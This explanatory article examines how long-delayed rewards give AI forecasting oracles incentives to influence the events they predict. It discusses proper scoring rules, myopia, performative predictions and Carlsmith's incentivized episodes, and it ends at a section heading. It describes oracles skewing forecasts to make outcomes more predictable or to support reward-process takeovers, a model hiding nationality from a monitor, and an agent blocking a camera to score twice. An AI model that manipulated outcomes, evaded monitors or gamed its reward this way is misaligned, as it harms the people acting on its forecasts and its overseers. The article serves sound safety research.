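# Rewarding AI forecasts on outcomes years away: long horizons and the incentive to influence events

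## Oracles, forecasts and how they are rewarded

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action, so it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Forecasting is an obvious use for an oracle. A government could ask how likely a war is, or a company could ask whether a drug will pass its trials, and anyone can check the answer once the outcome is known. Developers can also use that check to train the oracle, giving better forecasts a higher score. This becomes a problem when the check comes years later. If a forecast about 2036 is scored in 2036, anything that happens before then can affect the score, including events the forecast itself causes.

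Researchers discussed oracle AIs before any system could serve as one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared oracles with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and with "sovereign" AIs, which pursue their own goals. Superintelligent genies and sovereigns looked obviously dangerous, while oracles seemed more benign. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

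Part of the hope for oracles is that a system with one output gives its owners less to watch. The other part is that an oracle won't try to change the world. Heitzig (2026) describes the reasoning in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*: goal-directed systems are dangerous because they aim to change the world, and a system that only states its beliefs should never develop that aim. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed current version of this idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish predicting what agents will do, including agents that scheme and lie, from being an agent that picks its predictions to get something. They call a predictor "disinterested" if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Earlier oracle researchers mostly imagined a finished superintelligence and asked how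 to contain it, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

Confining an oracle isn't enough to make it safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly confined oracle still gives answers, and a skilled enough system might use those to trick, bribe or blackmail its way to more control. They deliberately assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with at least one available answer that would get it released. A design that is safe under that assumption should be safe in easier cases too. But a forecast can change events without any trickery, because people act on it. Researchers call a forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts a performative prediction.

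AI systems can already forecast well. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs regular contests between professional forecasters and AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points. Many AI forecasters search the web before answering, and a search is an action, so the word "oracle" fits them a little loosely, but developers score them the same way as oracles.

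### Training by reward

Developers usually start with a language model and train it by reward, which doesn't require anyone to tell the model how to forecast. The model answers a question and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on questions from Polymarket, a betting site. The model received a question and some news headlines from before the forecast date, reasoned about them, and gave one probability. In one procedure they tested, the model answered each question four times. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the four more likely, and answers that scored below it less likely.

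Small choices in the reward can strongly affect how overconfident a forecaster becomes. The standard version of that procedure also divides each comparison by how widely the four scores are spread. A forecaster needs the rare, large penalty for a confident miss in order to learn caution, and the division shrinks that penalty. Without other safeguards, the model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many landed on exactly 0 or 1. When Turtel and colleagues dropped the division, the share below 10% or above 90% fell to 7.9%.

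### The Brier score and the log score

Call the stated probability *p*, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, written as a reward, is

−(*y* − *p*)²

The best possible reward is 0 and the worst is −1. Someone who says 70% gets −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets −0.25 every time.

Turtel and colleagues used exactly this reward, and it is still common. *AlphaBet* (2026), a system for training forecasting agents, uses it in its main experiments. The reward comes from weather forecasting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Statisticians often leave out the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty, so in much of the literature a lower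 Brier score is better.

The main alternative is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is log *p* if the event occurs and log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Its best value is also 0, but it has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 1% to something that happens gets about −0.98 under the Brier score and about −4.6 under the log score (with natural logarithms), while one who gives it 0% gets minus infinity under the log score.

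Why do these formulas reward honesty? Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and wonders whether to say so, or to hedge at 50%, or to say 90% and look decisive. With the Brier score, a report of 90% earns −0.01 if it rains and −0.81 if it stays dry. She expects rain seven times in ten, so her average reward is

0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25

An honest report of 70% earns an average of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21, which is better. The table gives her average reward for four possible reports under both scores and under a third formula that uses the distance between *p* and *y*.

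| She reports | Brier score, −(*y* − *p*)² | Log score | Plain distance, −\|*y* − *p*\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 100% | −0.30 | minus infinity | −0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, her expected Brier and log scores are both best when she reports 70%. Scoring her by the plain distance between forecast and outcome rewards her most for claiming certainty, though the rule looks just as reasonable. Under plain distance, the best report is 1 whenever the true chance is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, a result Shalizi (2026) sets as an exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules*.

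For the Brier score, a line of algebra covers every possible report at once. Her average reward for saying *p* is

−0.21 − (*p* − 0.7)²

The second term is the extra penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at *p* = 0.7. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting the distribution the outcome really comes from, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Both the Brier score and the log score are strictly proper. The squared formula also works for quantities. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that if an oracle has to name a company's share price in three months and its penalty is the squared error, it does best by naming the price it expects on average.

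The other term, −0.21, measures how uncertain the weather is. It would be −0.25 for an event at even odds and about −0.01 for one that is 99% certain. The forecaster can't change this term, because her report doesn't affect the chance of rain. The argument for honesty assumes that the 70% stays the same whatever she reports, which is reasonable for rain but much less obviously so for share prices.

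A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that about 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% don't happen. So a good 70% forecast will get a reward of −0.49 fairly often. The averages in the table only appear over many questions, which is one reason Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 real questions and, in a later run, added 100,000 generated ones.

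### Resolution and delay

Here are two questions that an economic adviser might put to an oracle in December 2026:

- Will the central bank raise interest rates at its meeting next week?
- Will the national debt be larger than a year's national income at the end of 2036?

Each question takes a probability as its answer and will turn out yes or no, and the same formula can score both. A question resolves when events settle it, and its resolution date is the day people learn the result. The delay is the time between the answer and that date, which is about a week for the first question and ten years for the second.

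In practice, a training system can store a forecast and add the reward once the outcome is known. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this daily. At 20:00 each day, a model receives a batch of questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before giving its probabilities. The system saves the searches and the answers. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, fills in the reward for every question it can settle, and uses the completed records to update the model. Each record includes separate times for the prediction and the resolution.

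The two times in that bookkeeping can be more than a day apart. The debt question would fit into the same record, with a resolution time in 2036 and the reward left blank until then.

### Why people wanted a myopic oracle

In this literature, myopia means caring only about reward within some limited unit. A myopic system may know a great deal about the distant future but has nothing to gain from changing it.

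The usual way of training by reward is not myopic. When a system takes many actions in a row, training normally favours whatever raises the sum of the rewards from now on:

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the present action, *r*₂ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that brings little reward now can still be the best choice if it sets up a large reward later, which gives the agent a reason to plan. Setting γ to 0 leaves only *r*₁. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, shows that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its present reward but none to control any later state or reward, even if it knows how.

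*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes two safety benefits of an agent that plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. The agent never starts a long project, such as building up new capabilities, if all the benefits would arrive after its horizon. And if its designers have misjudged how good or bad some far-off event would be, the mistake has no immediate effect on safety, because the agent isn't planning for that event.

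The main worry with an oracle is that it will use one answer to make later ones easier. Suppose an oracle expects a thousand more questions about the same economy. If it cares about its total score, it might benefit from giving a slightly wrong answer today that makes the economy easier to predict. A myopic oracle, in the sense used in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), would not do this, because it makes each answer the best prediction it can, even if a worse one would make later questions easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke want the same restriction for one of their designs, but their reason is that several individually harmless answers might be dangerous together.

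Whether training produces such a system is less certain. Myopic training stops rewarding long plans, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the model has none. Rubi and Johannes, researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, think myopia is a plausible default for many ways of training an oracle, though nobody can yet guarantee or test for it.

They also distinguish two kinds of myopia. An oracle that is myopic per question optimizes only the accuracy of its current answer and ignores every other question. One that is myopic per period ignores whatever happens after a set period, such as the next month. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast of next week's interest rate decision, because the question resolves within the month and either kind of oracle has an incentive to answer accurately.

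This matters a great deal for the debt question. An oracle that is myopic per question still has a stake in 2036, because its answer will be scored on the outcome that year. An oracle that is myopic per month has no stake in 2036, but then it has no reason to answer the debt question well either. Rubi and Johannes also conclude that if only resolved forecasts count, the oracle has an incentive to be accurate only on forecasts that resolve within the period. Training in short steps doesn't solve this problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) looks at recommender systems that choose one video at a time but aim to maximise watch time over a whole session. It suggests that if the owners keep retraining such a system, its effective horizon may be the longest one in the measure it optimises. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the term "incentivized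 episode" for the period over which training pushes a model to take consequences into account. If developers score the ten-year question on its outcome, the reward depends on events ten years away, in which a myopic oracle was supposed to have no stake.

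## Why a late reward lengthens the training episode

Suppose an oracle answers the debt question in December 2026 with a probability of 80%. Over the next ten years, ministers, lenders and voters make decisions, some of them in response to that forecast. At the end of 2036, the training system looks up the debt, calculates the Brier score and adjusts the model.

In the simplest form of training by reward, the adjustment is

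change in the model ∝ (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability the oracle stated at time *t*, and π(*p*) is the model's chance of stating it. The last factor is the change to the model's parameters that would make *p* more likely. *R* is the score, which arrives at the resolution date *T*, and *b* is a typical score. Training makes an answer more likely if its score is higher than *b*.

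All the information the update contains about the world comes through *R*. The score depends on the outcome, which depends on whatever happened between *t* and *T*, including anything the answer caused. The 80% forecast might have scored well because the oracle understood the public finances, or because the forecast alarmed lenders, who demanded higher interest and so increased the debt. The update is the same in both cases. Over many questions, training favours answers that score well in either way, over the whole period from *t* to *T*. That period is a week for a question about next week's interest rate decision and ten years for the debt question.

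Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for not optimising. Training doesn't punish a model for ignoring later consequences, because they have no causal effect on any update. Carlsmith's example is a training run that starts on 1 January 2023 and ends on 1 July. The incentivized episode in that run can't be longer than six months, because no update could have depended on anything later, but it can easily be shorter. If a forecaster in the run answers a question in January and gets its score in March, the episode for that answer is about two months. Replay training uses questions that resolved before the model answers, so nothing the answer causes can affect the score.

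Carlsmith also considers training in which each update depends on an action's results a month later. A reward-seeking model would then have an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process, as long as it pays off within the month. For an oracle with a ten-year question, the same reasoning applies to any attempt that pays off by 2036.

The length of a forecast's training episode is easy to overlook because "episode" usually means something else. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a set starting point to success, failure or a time-out. By that definition, an oracle's episode ends when it answers, perhaps a minute after it began. Carlsmith calls natural-looking units like this "intuitive episodes" and warns that they may not match the period training actually covers, which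 for the debt question is ten years.

Setting γ to 0, the usual way to make training myopic, doesn't help. It removes *r*₂, *r*₃ and all later rewards from the sum, but the Brier score of 2036 is *r*₁. Farquhar and colleagues propose training a model only on the immediate reward for each step, but their method also requires that this reward not depend on observing what the step led to. Scoring a forecast on its outcome breaks that requirement.

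Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when the reward for one step depends on the result of a later step. In their experiment, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. When they trained each step only on its own reward, the model didn't use nationality. They then had a frozen model make the decision from the rewritten text, and rewarded the rewriting step with that decision's score. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hint.

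This experiment is the closest to the oracle's situation, because the model gave one answer, something else acted on it, and the score came from the result. The main difference is that the loan decision came back almost at once, so the model could try thousands of variations.

An oracle's long episode also contains unusually few actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety organisation, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. It argues that an AI needs enough actions within an episode to carry out a takeover, and that a single action would almost never be enough. In the debt forecast, the oracle acts only once, at the start, and the consequences play out over ten years.

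Answers the model gives after its forecast could give it more ways to influence the outcome. Rubi and Johannes distinguish an oracle that maximises its expected accuracy when it answers from one that optimises for having been accurate once the question resolves. The second kind will use any later chance to influence the outcome to make its forecast come true. Whether training encourages this depends on which answers the late score adjusts. If the 2036 score changes only the model's tendency to give the 2026 answer, training doesn't encourage the model to use its answers in 2030 to make that forecast come true. It would if the developers treated the whole decade as one long task and let the final score reinforce every answer in it.

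### Scoring in short periods

A developer might try to avoid the problem of ten years of consequences by building an oracle that optimizes only over the next month. The oracle would still need a score each month, and Rubi and Johannes consider two sources it could come from.

The reward could come from predictions still open at the end of the month. Someone would then have to put a value on the national debt forecast in January 2027, perhaps by comparing it with what markets or other forecasters expect by then. The oracle would have an incentive to influence how its open forecasts look at the end of the month, and also which ones resolve before then. Cutting the period to a week or a day would not remove the opportunity, because people can react to an answer as soon as they read it. For the debt question, this could even be worse than waiting until 2036, since it is probably easier to sway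 other forecasters than to change the national debt.

Developers could instead score the oracle only on resolved predictions. It would still gain by influencing whether and how forecasts resolve within the month, including old ones. The hope is that a month or less leaves it too little time to have much influence. But nobody could usefully ask such an oracle about 2036. Rubi and Johannes suggest that developers might chain short forecasts together to reach further ahead, as recursive forecasting does, but they aren't optimistic about short-period myopia as a way to get safe predictions.

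Myopia per question avoids the problem of valuing open forecasts, but it leaves the oracle with its ten-year stake in the debt.

### Whether training keeps to one question

Scoring questions separately may not be enough to ensure even myopia per question. Carlsmith describes a test by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which, each day, an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training treats each day separately, the agent should take the point. Carlsmith reports that agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, the kind in the formula above, took it. But some agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, gave points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though the method was set to ignore rewards from later days.

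Selection between models can also lengthen the training episode. Carlsmith imagines a developer who trains 1,000 agents on a hundred games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice early games to win the last one, if any agents are able to do that. A company that trains several forecasters and keeps the one with the best record over a season does something similar, though Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may be much weaker than the training updates.

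A model's own reasoning can also lead it to act as if it cared about later episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 essay, imagines a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes away 10 points in the next episode. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent thinks that earlier versions of itself reason exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed too, which leaves it at −9, whereas if it refrains, it can infer that its predecessor also refrained, which leaves it at 0. So it refrains, although it cares only about its own episode. The essay also considers an agent that doesn't know which episode it is in. If the 10-point penalty falls on every agent after the thousandth episode, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them does better by not pressing.

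A long delay makes this reasoning more relevant to oracles. Rubi and Johannes think a myopic oracle is especially likely to cooperate with its past and future selves if it expects more questions before the current one resolves, and with a ten-year question it can expect many. Training would tend to remove this cooperation only if it included cases where cooperating lowered the score.

Researchers have suggested other ways a model could develop long-term aims. A goal with no end date may be easier for training to find than a goal with one. A language model may imitate a person who has long-term plans. People who score answers immediately may judge them by their expected long-term effects, which would teach the model to consider those effects too. None of these depends on a late reward, so an oracle could develop long-term aims even if every question it answered resolved within a day.

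### Goals beyond the resolution date

A ten-year episode ending in 2036 doesn't directly train an oracle to care about anything after that year. Carlsmith makes this point about month-long episodes, noting that no training process can punish a model for neglecting events trillions of years away. If a model gives up reward within the month for the sake of something later, training will normally penalise it. The same is true whether the episode lasts five minutes or a year.

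Training can still produce goals that it doesn't directly reward. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time, since both goals could earn the same reward. Carlsmith thinks the chance of such a goal rises at least somewhat with longer episodes. A model trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, so it already has much of what it would need to pursue a longer-term goal. Carlsmith also has the intuition that a model trained to pursue goals over a year is more likely to end up with goals that extend indefinitely than one trained to pursue goals over five minutes, but he calls this intuition "very hazy" and doesn't know how to justify it.

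Developers want a long-range oracle to be able to reason about distant consequences, so training can't leave that ability out. But late rewards are a worry even if the oracle's goals don't extend past the resolution date, because ten years is long enough for it to gain from changing a government's policy.

### Models retire before the reward arrives

Developers replace their leading models within months. The model that answered the debt question in 2026 will be out of use long before the reward arrives in 2036, so the reward will come too late to change it. Carlsmith describes the same problem with training a model to maximise a company's profit over the next year. It is a poor strategy to let the model act, wait a year, reward it and repeat this many times, because "there isn't enough time".

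Training a model to forecast is a little easier than training one to run a company, since a developer can ask ten thousand ten-year questions on one day and score them all together. But the developer still gets only one round of updates per decade. A model would learn to exploit its influence by repeatedly trying answers and getting scores, and a single round gives it little chance to do that.

The developers could use the 2036 scores to train whatever model they have by then, instead of the 2026 model that made the forecasts. That training would make the newer model more likely to answer as the 2026 model did when it scored well, including when it scored well by influencing events.

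Forecasting companies mostly don't wait for open questions to resolve. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes an agent that was leading a field of 163 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament. The company did most of the work that led to that ranking on questions that had already resolved.

The realistic case today is live training with a delay of weeks or months. A model can answer in March, receive its score in May and still be in use in August. A developer could also give a provisional reward immediately and correct it as the outcome becomes clearer. That would keep training fast, but the incentivized episode would last until the final correction.

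Developers have a reason to lengthen the delay before the reward. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026) describes an imaginary 2032 model called Requiem. Its developers could reward it on real outcomes only when a forecast resolved within about a month, and they graded its longer forecasts on how good they looked at the time. Its one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. Its three-month forecasts are polished and persuasive but turn out wrong, even on points the model should have been able to get right. Requiem could have made good long-range forecasts, but its training never rewarded it for their accuracy.

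A developer might respond by promising the model a reward once the question resolves. The promise itself doesn't lengthen the incentivized episode, because no update depends on the outcome until the developer gives the reward. It influences the model through what the model wants and believes. Arun points out that the model has to believe the developers will keep their promise, and that they must still control the reward when the date comes. If the model expects misaligned AIs to control it by then, it has an incentive to give the answer those AIs would reward. Redwood Research raises the more speculative possibility that an AI that cares about reward far into the future might help with a takeover because it expects the AIs that take over to reward it afterwards. A promised reward can therefore give a model a stake in who is in charge when the question resolves, even if it never receives an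 update based on the outcome.

### Incentives and what training selects

The reasoning so far infers what an oracle is likely to do from what would earn it a high score. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to that step in a 2019 online discussion of oracle designs. He argued that even if manipulating people is the best way to get a high reward, training won't necessarily produce a manipulative model, because the trained model may not be trying to get a high reward. Christiano wanted arguments to start from selection, by showing that training could reach a model with the property in question and would in fact find it.

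How much this weakens the case depends on how the outcome enters the training. Christiano had in mind developers who collect data while a model is in use, and then search for the version of the model that best predicts the data. With the Brier score, such a search looks for internal numbers θ that make

(*y* − *p*_θ)²

as small as possible on average, where *p*_θ is what a model with those numbers would say. By the time the search begins, *y* is a fixed entry in the records. A candidate model gets credit for matching the outcome but none for having caused it, since it never gave the answer that people acted on.

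The update at the start of this section instead reinforces the answer the oracle gave, using a score that the answer may have helped to produce. If people saw and acted on that answer, its effects are part of what training rewards. A long delay therefore matters much more when developers reinforce an oracle's own published answers than when they fit a new model to old outcomes. Both methods can use the same questions and Brier score, so the scoring rule alone isn't enough to tell which method a developer is using.

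Christiano's objection is also weaker if a model has already learned to seek reward. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and adjusts its actions to fit its estimate of what the grader rewards. It is reasonable to predict such a model's behaviour by working out what would earn it a high score. Redwood Research thinks current models show early signs of similar motivations.

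Some evidence suggests that incentives can be a poor guide to what training produces. In theory, almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to avoid shutdown, gather resources and evade oversight. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether reinforcement learning brings out this kind of reasoning. They gave the same 76 tasks to versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think released from successive stages of its training. When the model had only learned to imitate example answers, 25% of its responses showed such reasoning. The figure rose to 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, peaked at 46% about 200 steps into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and fell to 12% in the final version.

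A single test of the finished model would have missed the rise, and a test at step 200 would have given the opposite impression of where training was heading. The exact percentages are uncertain. With 76 tasks, the 95% interval at the peak runs from 34% to 58%, and the two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the responses at that stage. Alparslan and colleagues also measured the model's written responses, not its goals. And since the rewards came from tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers immediately, influencing events months away could not have raised the model's reward. The result is a good reason to test for a trait instead of assuming it, but it provides little evidence about forecasters with late rewards.

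### Experiments with longer horizons

Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon more directly, in a small grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, which is meant to limit the agent to scoring once. But if the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera to block its view, it can then push both into the hole and score twice.

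Blocking the camera is worthwhile only for an agent that looks far enough ahead to count the extra point. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised and how good its guidance was about which moves were promising. With good guidance, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With poor guidance, the agent could not do the task at all if its horizon was too short. Because the agent found its strategy by calculating the value of each position, the experiment shows clearly which behaviour the incentive favours, but it is weaker evidence about what a language model would learn in training.

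The length of training examples can change how language model agents behave. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained models to imitate a stronger one working at a computer's command line. They cut off the examples at different lengths, from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). Models trained on the shortest examples tended to stop too early and solved 24 tasks. Those trained with a 12,000-token limit solved 29 and were better at recovering from errors. With a 16,000-token limit, the number fell to 26, and successful runs were about 18% longer than with the 12,000-token limit, which Dang and colleagues interpreted as too much persistence. The models learned by imitation, so they were not rewarded for a distant result.

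Learning often gets harder when the reward depends on a distant result. *h1* (2025) analyses a simple model in which an answer is rewarded only if every step is correct. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a 20-step answer gets the reward about 12% of the time and a 50-step answer about 0.5% of the time, so a model early in training has almost nothing to learn from. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end of a long task also doesn't show which of the many decisions mattered. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), agents allowed up to 20 steps learned slowly for this reason, though they ended up ahead on tasks that needed exploration.

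The difficulty in those results comes mostly from having many actions share one reward. A forecast is a single answer, so a late reward might still teach an oracle about influence. However, luck in the outcome hides the effect of influence. An honest 70% forecast scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. If one style of answer gained an average of 0.01 by influencing events, it would take about 2,700 scored answers in each style for the gain to stand out from luck by two standard errors. Turtel and colleagues trained on 10,000 real questions, so a training run could include enough answers if the same style works across many questions.

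The delay limits how often a developer can repeat the process. In a year, a model can go through about fifty rounds of answering, scoring and updating with a one-week delay, but only two with a six-month delay.

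## How an answer can change the outcome it is scored on

Most research on scoring rules assumes without saying so that a forecast has no effect on the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites an early paper that stated the assumption, in which the computer scientist John McCarthy (1956) assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. For the national debt, this assumption is false as soon as a lender reads the forecast and acts on it, and the argument that scoring rules reward honest reports no longer holds.

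The term "performative prediction" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an action, such as "I apologize". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. The 2026 paper's examples include a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested.

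A self-fulfilling forecast makes itself come true, and a self-defeating forecast prevents what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. The records then make the first model look accurate even if treatment would have saved the patient, and make the second look wrong because the extra care worked.

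After the oracle publishes a forecast *p* for an event, the event happens with probability *f*(*p*). The forecast is a fixed point if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

According to Heitzig, the economist Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that public forecasts of social events couldn't be accurate, but in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved that an accurate forecast does exist under certain conditions. For a yes-or-no question, the event's chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. If the chance changes smoothly as the forecast moves between those values, the two must be equal at some point.

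The proof doesn't apply if people's reaction jumps at some threshold. Boeken and colleagues imagine policy makers who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above one half, and suppose that distancing always works. No forecast is then accurate, because any forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many.

### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability of an event is

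*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + *bp*

where *p* is the published forecast and *b* is the answer's influence. If the oracle publishes 0%, the event has a 30% chance, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds *b* points to that chance. With *b* = 0.3, for example, a forecast of 50% raises it to 45%.

The oracle's average reward under the Brier score is

−*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*²

Substituting 0.3 + *bp* and collecting terms gives

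−0.3 + (0.6 − *b*)*p* − (1 − 2*b*)*p*²

If *b* is below 0.5, this curve has a single peak, at

*p* = (0.6 − *b*) / (2(1 − 2*b*))

The best report reaches 100% when *b* is about 0.47 and stays there for any stronger influence. The fixed point is 0.3/(1 − *b*).

| Influence *b* | Best-scoring report | Chance of the event after that report | Fixed point | Average reward for the best-scoring report | Average reward for the fixed point |
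|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | −0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 0.05 | 30.6% | 31.5% | 31.6% | −0.2160 | −0.2161 |
| 0.3 | 37.5% | 41.3% | 42.9% | −0.2438 | −0.2449 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 90% | 75% | −0.1000 | −0.1875 |

With an influence of 0.05, the best-scoring report is about one percentage point too low, which hardly matters. With an influence of 0.6, the oracle could report 75% and be exactly right, but it scores better by reporting 100%, even though this raises the event's chance to only 90%.

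Honesty and score come apart because the average reward has two parts:

−*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) − (*p* − *f*(*p*))²

The first part is the event's uncertainty, which was fixed in the rain example but can be changed by this oracle. The second part is the penalty for an inaccurate report. At the fixed point the penalty is zero, and because it is a square, it stays tiny if the oracle moves its report slightly. The uncertainty changes in direct proportion to the move. A slightly dishonest report therefore adds almost no penalty, and it raises the score if it pushes the event towards certainty.

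The oracle gains by pushing towards whichever outcome is already more likely. With *b* = 0.3, an honest forecast would leave the event at 42.9%, so the oracle gains by reporting too low a number, which makes the event less likely. With *b* = 0.6, the event is already more likely than not, so the oracle gains by reporting too high a number. If *b* is exactly 0.4, the fixed point is 50%, and an honest forecast scores best.

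Influence can also be negative. Suppose *b* is −0.2 because people take precautions when they read a warning. The fixed point is then 25%, but the oracle scores best by reporting 28.6%. The exaggerated warning makes people more careful, which lowers the event's probability to 24.3%.

Switching to the log score doesn't help, because proper scoring rules give higher scores on average when the outcome is closer to certain, as Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Hudson worries that oracles could push the world to be more predictable, with bad effects on things like inflation and crime. Rubi and Johannes note that the most predictable worlds may be ones where all humans are dead. An oracle that maximizes only its score on the current question has a narrower incentive, since it gains only by making that question's answer more predictable.

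The table also suggests that training by trial and error is much more likely to teach a model to exploit its influence on questions where that influence is strong. With *b* = 0.3, the best-scoring report beats the honest one by only about 0.001, and it would take about 61,000 scored answers of each kind to distinguish that gain from luck at two standard errors. With *b* = 0.6, the gain is almost 0.09, and about 70 answers of each kind would be enough.

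A model could also learn to influence outcomes through its forecasts without trial and error. Hudson suggests that it might learn to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score. If it learned this on old questions, where the honest answer always scores best, it might keep doing it once people started acting on its answers.

### Several forecasts that would each come true

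Some events have more than one fixed point, meaning a forecast that proves accurate once people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for how readers react, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would prove accurate.

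The Brier score gives the same average reward, −0.09, for the accurate forecasts of 10% and 90%, although the bank is probably safe after the first and probably suffers a run after the second. Under this formula, the oracle earns its highest average reward, −0.054, by reporting that a run is certain. That report gives the bank a 94.6% chance of a run, compared with 10% if the newspaper had printed a forecast of 10%.

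Heitzig worries that an oracle can choose among several answers that would each come true if given. If a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% are all such answers, then by picking one the oracle decides something about her future that she didn't ask it to decide. A capable system could learn to use that choice to get outcomes it prefers. Heitzig doesn't think the influence itself is the problem, because people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them.

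Rubi and Johannes are a little more optimistic. They expect self-fulfilling forecasts to look good to the people who receive them, since people who foresee a bad result from an action usually won't take it. But they note an exception for actions that make sense for each person and hurt everyone when many people take them, such as selling shares because the market is about to fall. Bank runs are another example, because a depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw their money is right to withdraw too.

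### How far the best report can be from the truth

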